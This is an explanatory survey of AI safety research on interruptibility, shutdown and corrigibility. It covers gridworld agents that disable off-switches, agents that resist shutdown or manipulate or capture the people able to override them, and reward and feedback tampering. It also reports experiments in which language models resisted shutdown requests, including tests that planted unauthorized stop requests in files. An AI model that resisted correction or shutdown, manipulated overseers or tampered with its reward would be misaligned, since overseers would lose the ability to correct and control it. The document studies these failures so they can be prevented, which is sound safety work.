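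In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky lies between the agent and gold worth 50 points. Drinking it earns 5 points, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. The designers want the agent to leave the off-switch alone and walk around the whisky.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off-switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
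| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm avoided the whisky without also disabling the switch. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent will walk straight to the gold after drinking it, just as it values the corridor as if nobody will stop the robot there.

Langlois and Everitt simplified Whisky-Gold by shrinking the grid. Stumbling about does little harm on a small grid, so they also made drunken moves tend away from the gold. The result for virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch is also less steady than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies. They attributed the switching to a learning rate that never decreased.

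The result depends on whether the modified action enters the target. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to the difference between on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the behaviour they are following, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about the best behaviour while following another. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaved like Q-learning.

Whether a learner ignores overrides can depend on a small technical setting, the number of steps it looks ahead before relying on its own estimates. Leike and colleagues trained a more elaborate relative of Q-learning with this set to one step. They noted that with three steps it would quickly learn to avoid the whisky, because the drunken moves would then be part of the target it learns from. By the same reasoning, looking three steps ahead would let a supervisor's overrides affect what it learns.

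### The same event under two labels

According to Langlois and Everitt, an algorithm can ignore human overrides and still heed physical damage only if the designer chooses which interventions count as action modifications and which as part of the world. The designer makes this choice through the log the agent learns from.

Suppose the painting robot has no supervisor, but worn steering rolls it back into the garage on half of its steps in the street. If the log records the action carried out, each failure is logged as going in, and Q-learning keeps sending the robot outside. If the log records the action chosen, each failure is logged as painting, earning nothing and ending up in the garage. The entry for painting in the street then falls from 2 to 1.27 and the entry for the doorway car falls to 1.63, so Q-learning keeps the robot inside. A designer who logs the action carried out for overrides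 and the action chosen for faults can have one Q-learner that ignores supervisors and avoids damage.

The states and rewards are identical in the two stories, so the learner could not have worked out the labels from them. The right labels also do not depend on whether a person or a machine intervenes. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for several ways a drone can lose control of its own steering. A remote pilot may take over, or an automatic collision-avoidance system may do so without any human choice at the time. The drone may also lose its radio link or be hijacked. Designers would presumably want the drone to accept the pilot and the collision-avoidance system, and to guard against the lost link and the hijacker, even though the hijacker's takeover is as much a human choice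 as the pilot's. To choose the labels, designers need to decide whether an intervention is legitimate, which is a judgement about values.

Relabelling also requires that the modification depend only on the current state and what the policy would do there. Suppose a supervisor reads the robot's whole policy, finds that it would speed past a school, and holds it in the garage today. The hold depends on what the robot would do elsewhere, so the designer cannot treat it as a fact about the garage. Some impairments may fail this requirement too. If engineers compress a neural network to fit on cheaper hardware, its errors in one situation can depend on the whole network.

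Orseau and Armstrong warn that throwing away the interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if supervisors stop only the runs that are going badly, the remaining runs make a risky plan look safe.

Many robotics researchers want the learner to heed overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores a person's takeovers as demonstrations for the robot to learn from. An override that only stops the robot contains less information. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander and a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid these stops kept the lander away from the ground. Their own method also kept the lander's behaviour close to an earlier, imperfect policy, and it landed.

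### Doubts about the incentive diagrams

Langlois and Everitt used causal influence diagrams to classify each algorithm's incentives. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, say that the way these diagrams showed the policy "led to some confusion". An arrow ran from the modification to the policy, which a reader could take to mean that the agent finds out whether an override is coming before it acts. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the agent chooses without that information, and its choice affects the world only through the action carried out. A separate part of the diagram shows that the agent's rule for choosing depends on how overrides generally work.

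Kenton and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the method, because the same diagram can fit two systems with different incentives. In their example, a recommender earns reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. The diagram shows no path by which the recommender could gain from changing the user's opinions. But if the designers built the model from past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations shape its predictions, and the recommender adapts to those reactions. They conclude that the diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing everything except the agent's decisions are independent of one another, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications affected. Neither the proofs about Q-learning and virtual Sarsa nor the gridworld results rely on the diagrams.

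### From small tables to language models

The proofs cover agents that can list every state in a table and return to each one indefinitely. A language-model agent rarely encounters the same conversation twice, so what it learns from one override depends on how its network generalizes. It may also have learned about supervisors and off-switches from text before task training, whereas a Q-learner has no information beyond its table.

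Language agents are also trained on a different objective. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes it as maximizing the total reward of an episode, with reward only at the end and usually no discount. Of the objectives Langlois and Everitt analyse, this is closest to the one behind evolution strategies, which takes overrides into account. If a supervisor blocks an agent's email and the task fails as a result, the final reward of zero counts against every step that led to the block.

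But an objective does not determine what a particular algorithm will learn. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when the reward that follows is better than expected. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three levers worth 1, 0 and −1 points. The modification favoured whichever levers the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst lever and averaged 0.55 points. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa put all of it on the best lever and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better levers and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work, so their results don't predict how a policy-gradient learner will treat overrides.

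*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing language-model agents by changing the user's request partway through a task and counting how many reach the new goal within a given number of further actions. The models differed in how fast they adapted and in how many eventually succeeded. The test measures whether an agent can follow a correction, but an agent that does this well could still learn, over many corrected runs, to avoid further corrections.

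The drone experiments come closer to the question of training. Conrad and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient method that developers also use for language models. For steps when a supervisor was steering, they left the drone's proposals out of the policy update, because the result of the supervisor's turn isn't evidence about the turn the drone had proposed. But they still used those steps to train the critic, a second network that predicts future reward, so an override can still count against whatever the drone did beforehand. The overrides came at random times during training, which gave the drones little opportunity to learn to avoid them. A supervisor who responds to what the drone is doing would be a harder test.

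Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens after the drone regains control. The drone relies on a memory of recent observations, which becomes less useful after someone else has been steering. They compared pairs of flights that were identical except for the override. In 15% of the pairs, a standard drone collided after regaining control but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. The figure fell to between 4% and 6% in three designs that gave the network information about when a supervisor had replaced its action and what action it had proposed. Clearing the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more common.

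An agent that learns nothing from overrides may still need to know about them while it is working. A language-model agent's memory is largely the text of the session. If a supervisor cancels a payment and the text doesn't record the cancellation, the agent will probably continue as though the payment had gone through.

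## Should an agent be indifferent to correction, learn from it or protect it?

Q-learning ignores a supervisor's overrides because its update rule leaves them out. An agent that plans ahead can foresee that somebody will stop it, so its designers have to decide how it should value being stopped. They can make it indifferent to being stopped, have it treat a stop as information about what people want, or give it a reason to preserve people's ability to stop it.

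*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four properties of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the fault. It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes, so it builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

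Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. (They did not expect anyone to control a powerful system this way, but a button is simple enough to analyse.) They looked for a score that would

1. give the agent an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press;
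4. give it an incentive to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise leave it pursuing its ordinary task.

Designers might penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, but as with an impact penalty, the agent would search for ways around the definitions of those acts. Soares and colleagues think designers should not run such a search even if they expect it to fail. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, and want instead to remove the agent's motive for deceiving people or blocking the button.

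### Compensating the agent

Suppose that finishing its work is worth 10 points to the painting robot, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected score is 5 points. If it blocks the button, it loses 1 point but is guaranteed to finish, which gives it 9 points, so it blocks the button.

Giving the robot a flat 15 points for shutting down creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 12.5 points on average, but frightening the operator into pressing it is worth 15. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to get itself shut down. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both motives, but only until the score the robot could expect from staying on changed.

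Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong introduced, recalculates the payment for each action. If U_N is the score for the ordinary task and U_S is a score that rewards shutting down, the agent maximizes

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where a is what the agent does before it finds out about the button. In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10 if the robot leaves the button alone. That choice is then worth 10 points whether or not the operator presses, while blocking is still worth 9. The robot leaves the button alone and gains nothing by frightening the operator. It also shuts down when told to, because by then f is fixed and only U_S can still vary.

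However, the compensation also covers losses the robot should avoid. Suppose somebody offers it a bet before the operator decides. The robot wins 1 point if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does.

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Compensation f | Value to the robot | Average without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the bet | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Accept the bet | 11 | −1,000 | 1,011 | 11 | −494.5 |

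Soares and colleagues prove that, until it learns whether its shutdown button has been pressed, an agent made indifferent to the button behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will press it. It will accept any gain in the case where nobody presses the button, however much is lost in the case where somebody does.

For the same reason, it has no incentive to keep the button working. In one of their examples, an agent writes software for construction machinery. The agent won't make the small extra effort needed for the machinery to stop on a shutdown command, even if U_S assigns very low utility to machinery that keeps running. The agent therefore fails the fourth condition.

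It can also fail the third. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. It values each plan by what happens if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues add that an agent unable to reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button. If people tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

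Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. Jessica Taylor's agent, which ignores its own effect on the button, reasons in this way. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the approach causal indifference and have the agent maximize

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

where "do" fixes the state of the button regardless of what the agent has done. Accepting the bet is now worth 11 − 1,000 = −989, and declining it is worth 10. The mechanical arm adds nothing, because the coin is still fair when the calculation fixes the button as unpressed. This agent prepares for both cases and avoids building machines that it couldn't shut down.

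But Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed. If the robot finds that its paint gives off poisonous fumes, telling the operator will probably lead them to press the button. The robot has no motive either to hide the fumes or to mention them.

### Correction as evidence

An agent can instead welcome correction as a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

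Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm.

In general, the robot's incentive to defer is

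Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the chance that the human allows it. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human stopping the robot when its action would be harmful, rather than at random. If lightning had a 40% chance of switching the robot off, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than acting at once. The same would be true if a human pressed the button at random 40% of the time. The human in the example also stops the robot 40% of the time, but only in the harmful cases. This gives an agent a reason to value a human response differently from a mechanical consequence, but only because the response carries information, not because a person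 chose it. A fume detector that stopped the robot in exactly the same cases would be worth as much as the human.

If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, in both good and bad cases, deferring is worth 6 − 10e.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

If the human's error rate is above 40%, the robot does better to bypass the human. This threshold equals the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so a human error rate above 5% would be enough to favor acting. The robot would bypass the human even if its confidence were unjustified.

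Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the probability that the human allows an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random, like a lightning strike.

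*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) summarizes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

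Making the robot as uncertain as possible would lead it to propose poor actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Sometimes a robot should ignore a correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But in their model the robot estimates how often the human errs, so an overconfident robot could wrongly ignore a competent operator.

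The off switch is also the robot's only source of information in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already described a related failure in an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent would learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it would still resist being turned off while it was drugging them. The programmers' feedback could improve its estimates of what satisfies people without correcting the mistaken goal they had given it.

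### Why caring about people is not enough

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers agents that no longer expect to learn from correction. Clark calls a goal settled if the agent thinks an override would improve neither the goal nor how the agent pursues it. People's power to override the agent is then only a risk to the goal, whatever the goal is.

If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to get rid of people, since that would defeat the goal. But it can reduce the risk of an override without harming most people, because only a few can override it. Suppose an agent looks after a million people, each with a welfare of 1, and ten of them can stop it. The agent estimates that the possibility of being stopped reduces expected welfare by 1%, or 10,000 units. Even if gaining control over the ten overseers destroyed all their welfare, the loss would be only 10 units.

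In this example, 10,000 people would have to share the power to stop the agent for the loss to match the gain. Clark derives a similar threshold, which requires the share of the population that holds the override to be at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would recover by capturing the override. The simplest form of this threshold assumes that total welfare equals the highest value the goal could reach.

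The argument also assumes that the agent adds up welfare person by person, that capturing the overseers harms nobody else, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. If everyone disliked living under machine-controlled overseers, the harm would extend to all one million people. Clark considers the assumption about correction the most important. An agent that expects oversight to be worth keeping would give full weight to losing it, however few people exercised it. Clark does not predict how strong the incentive will be in real systems, and notes that it is unclear how many of them have settled goals.

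### Protecting the ability to correct

Carey and Everitt try to specify what an agent must preserve for people to stay in control. Let H = 0 mean that a person asks the agent to shut down, and S = 0 mean that the agent and everything it has built really do shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the person. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so a request always leads to a shutdown.
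- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be worse off if the agent continued.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so shutting the agent down is not expected to do net harm.

Without the last requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network that would fail without it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three requirements never leaves the person with an expected utility below a neutral level.

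Carey and Everitt contrast it with an agent that shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what anybody asks. Such a chatbot could manipulate and disobey its user, yet still work out what they valued and stop at the right moment. It would fail the user if they came to care about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together protect people through such changes of mind, as long as the changes don't make them less vigilant.

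Building such an agent is harder. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for corrections. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations. Other AIs could debate a plan's merits in front of the person, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. For caution, they suggest impact penalties such as attainable utility preservation.

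In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition that does not refer to people. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. An agent with such preferences can prefer a two-step trajectory in which it makes three paperclips to one in which it makes two, but it has no preference between a one-step trajectory and a two-step one.

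Thornley argues that this does not make the agent choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because a competent agent never treats either length as impossible and so is choosing between gambles that cover the same lengths. In Thornley's example, an agent that resists gives up one paperclip but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| Action | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Average |
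|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately at each length and allows shutdown because doing so is better at both. Thornley compares this agent to a customer who has no preference among ice cream flavours, and so won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks their free one.

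The agent can still invest for the future. Under a further condition that Thornley derives, the agent adds up what an action would earn at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking $1 now and nothing later scores 1 + 1 = 2, while taking nothing now and $3 later scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you'll be better off having kept the money whether or not you are jailed, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails there only because people prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The agent has no corresponding preference for running longer.

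That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent may still be less useful. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, trained agents to choose at random between trajectory lengths. In an example from Thorstad, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many. Thorstad calls this a safety tax and argues that it is justified only if the danger is real.

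Thornley's condition also applies equally to an operator's command and a power cut, since both end the trajectory. A neutral agent wouldn't spend resources on a spare battery, and it wouldn't spend them on repairing its off switch unless its designers gave it a separate preference for doing so. It could also block shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

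The agent may also resist if it treats surviving a shutdown it resisted as evidence of its own power. If that evidence led it to expect ten paperclips in the second step, allowing shutdown would no longer be better at both lengths. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of its power.

Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal instead of adding it to other goals. An agent that aimed to meet all four of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility would have a reason to repair its off switch, unlike a neutral agent or one with utility indifference.

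### Causing a request

The proposals differ in whether they give an agent a reason to prevent a shutdown request or to cause one.

| Approach | Does the agent have a reason to prevent a request? | Does it have a reason to cause one? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only if the request would follow good news | Only after bad news |
| Causal indifference | No | No |
| Off-switch game | Yes, if it trusts its own judgement over the human's | Yes, in the same circumstances |
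| Shutdown instructability | It must not prevent requests that are needed | The definition allows it |
| Preferences only between equal lengths | Not if it costs anything, with rare exceptions | Not if it costs anything, with rare exceptions |

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests altogether, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The painting robot with the poisonous fumes is a milder case, since its operator would want to hear about the fumes even though the news would lead to a shutdown. Reporting a broken safety measure, which is one of the marks of corrigibility, can also lead to a shutdown.

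But without the ban, Thorstad's version of the problem doesn't rule out frightening the operator into pressing the button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap. Their definition excludes threats and deception that keep a person from requesting a needed shutdown, but an agent could still manipulate the person into being vigilant if it did enough good elsewhere to compensate. Someone who asks for shutdowns far too often also counts as vigilant. A better rule would let the robot report the fumes but not invent them, and it would have to depend on how the robot brought about the request.

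Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such AIs would lack some of the dangerous subgoals that other agents would have, and that an AI shutting itself down could alert people to dangerous capabilities. They also argue that their proposal can overcome the objection that these AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down.

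Thorstad doubts that building agents that accept shutdown is as hard as this research assumes. An agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, just as Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Thorstad argues that agents would resist an urgent, well-explained request only if they were badly confused about human preferences or cared little about them.

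Clark's agent expects to learn nothing from the request to stop, though it is neither confused nor uncaring. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether capable agents will continue to treat such requests as evidence. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its goal would prefer to defer under conditions like those of the off-switch game.

### How current models respond to shutdown requests

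Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and announced partway through that they would be shut down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that developers should make such instructions clear and explain them, but that one study of a harmless task provides little evidence about catastrophes.

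In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They cut off recordings of an agent's work at some point, added a request to stop, and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (working through a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recordings of real developers' sessions). They tested seven models on each task or session, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorized operator.

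Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted an unauthorized stop request in a file or query result that the model read while working, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
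|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with planted ones. Fable 5 hardly ever obeyed planted requests but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed all the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. Some apparent resistance to correction may therefore be uncertainty about whether the request comes from an authorized person.

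Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. The most common reason given there was that the task came first (26% of non-compliant responses). Another 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the reply for postponing, so the count probably includes some simple mistakes. Models' explanations may also differ from the real causes of their behaviour.

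The wording of the request mattered as well. In the tests without a signature check, when a message said that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, models ignored it in 0.9% of cases on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench. When a message warned that they had nearly used up their computing budget and told them to stop, they ignored it in 20.6% and 31.1% of cases. But a budget warning can also sound like a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 responded to one by saying it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The difference therefore doesn't show that models give more weight to people than to automatic notices.

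Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.975 and the SWE-chat ones 0.788, close to the 0.807 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore less likely to reflect models behaving well because they recognized a test. In the SWE-chat sessions, four of the seven models complied every time, while Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of tests.

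All of these tests begin after somebody has decided to stop the agent, and its only goals are the tasks in the recordings. The tests do not measure whether an agent would influence that decision. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would appear fully compliant.

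## What if people's reactions are also the agent's measure of success?

An agent can also learn what its task is from people's reactions, which gives it a reason to influence those reactions. Suppose an inspector grades each car that the painting robot finishes, and the grades become the robot's reward. The robot can earn a high grade by painting well, but also by parking the car with its streaky side to the wall, flattering the inspector, or persuading the inspector that streaks look good.

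None of the treatments of other human responses works for the inspector's mark. If an impact penalty counts the mark, the robot gains by avoiding inspection. If the penalty exempts it, the robot is free to flatter the inspector. If the designers make the robot's score independent of everything the inspector does, good and bad work earn the same score and the robot learns nothing. The designers want the robot to influence the mark only through the paint, not through anything else it does to the inspector. But both kinds of influence act through the inspector's judgment, so the designers can't tell from the mark alone which one produced it.

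### What counts as feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the process that produces an agent's reward into a program that turns information into a number, the source of that information, and a way for people to update the program. An agent can interfere with any of them:

- It can rewrite the reward code. The painting robot might edit the file so that every car earns full marks.
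- It can falsify the reward's inputs. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and it stops driving.
- It can tamper with feedback, which means influencing how people train or update the program. An agent might avoid the one person who would correct its goal.

The boundaries depend on what the designers treat as the program. Turning the streaky side of the car to the wall falsifies an input if a camera feeds a fixed scoring program, but it is feedback tampering if an inspector's marks train the program.

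Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking a condition that designers rely on to bring the program into line with the task they intended. These conditions include the agent leaving the code alone and not interfering with the feedback. The robot can therefore affect its marks by painting without tampering, but the designers have to specify which other effects are improper.

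Their gridworld makes the problem concrete. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and earns, at each step,

reward = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks instead. A user stands on one square and sets both numbers correctly if the agent steps there. The numbers also have squares of their own, and stepping on one flips it between −1 and 1. The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the numbers. With one diamond and two rocks, the rewards per step once everything is in place are:

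| What the agent does | Reward it observes | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips a number so that both are 1, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it observes takes the last option. The middle option is also tampering, even though the agent only avoids being where the user could correct it and does nothing to the user or the numbers.

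### Changing what the feedback can do

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function might later change. The agent then gains nothing by flipping a number in the function, because it still judges the result by the current version. However, an agent that plans ahead may foresee that a corrected reward function would make it stop gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has a reason to preserve its current function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

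The agent must therefore also plan as if its present reward function will control all its later actions. It then has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the gridworld, the user's square lies on the direct route to the diamond, so the agent crosses the square, receives the correction and collects the diamond. This design removes the causal link from later reward functions to the present score. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may work this way without modification, which would be consistent with its ignoring overrides.

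The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Direct learning separates reward from feedback. The agent treats what the user really wants as an unknown fact and the feedback as evidence about it. Altering the evidence doesn't change the fact, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room. In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather.

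The designers of a direct learner must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relation from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If its model reflects that a threatened user will say anything, the agent gains nothing by making a threat, because the user's answer isn't evidence of what the user wants. But designers often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, and an agent with such a model takes an answer given under pressure at face value. A wrong model can also lead the agent to dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

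Counterfactual reward uses the feedback that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, so the agent's real actions can't affect the feedback that sets its reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If its goal is what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

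The drawback is that people often learn what they want by seeing what they get. Suppose an owner asks for a pink car, sees the first door and hates it. If the safe policy was to leave the car alone, the owner would never have seen a pink door and would still want the car pink, so by this method the robot should keep painting. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real update about what people want for this reason. They suggest combining approaches, so that the agent learns people's goals by one of these methods but has no reason to resist if people replace that method.

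### Asking the mother or the father

Armstrong and colleagues ask how to tell whether an agent is learning a goal or choosing one. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so a child with that goal earns 10 points, compared with 1 for a child who aims to be a doctor.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy changes the goal it can expect to end up with. In symbols, it is unriggable if

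Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π, where h is a possible course of events and R is the reward function the agent learns from it. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world fix the goal and the agent can only discover them. The same question to the same parents can fall into any of these classes, depending on what they would answer.

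| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Class |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | No change on average, but it settles the goal if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | It decides the goal | Riggable |

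In the riggable case, the child asks the mother even if doing so costs a point, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 point it would earn after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse for either career, since a banker would have 9 points instead of 10 and a doctor would have 0 instead of 1. The child accepts the loss because its choice of parent determines which career's scale is used to score it.

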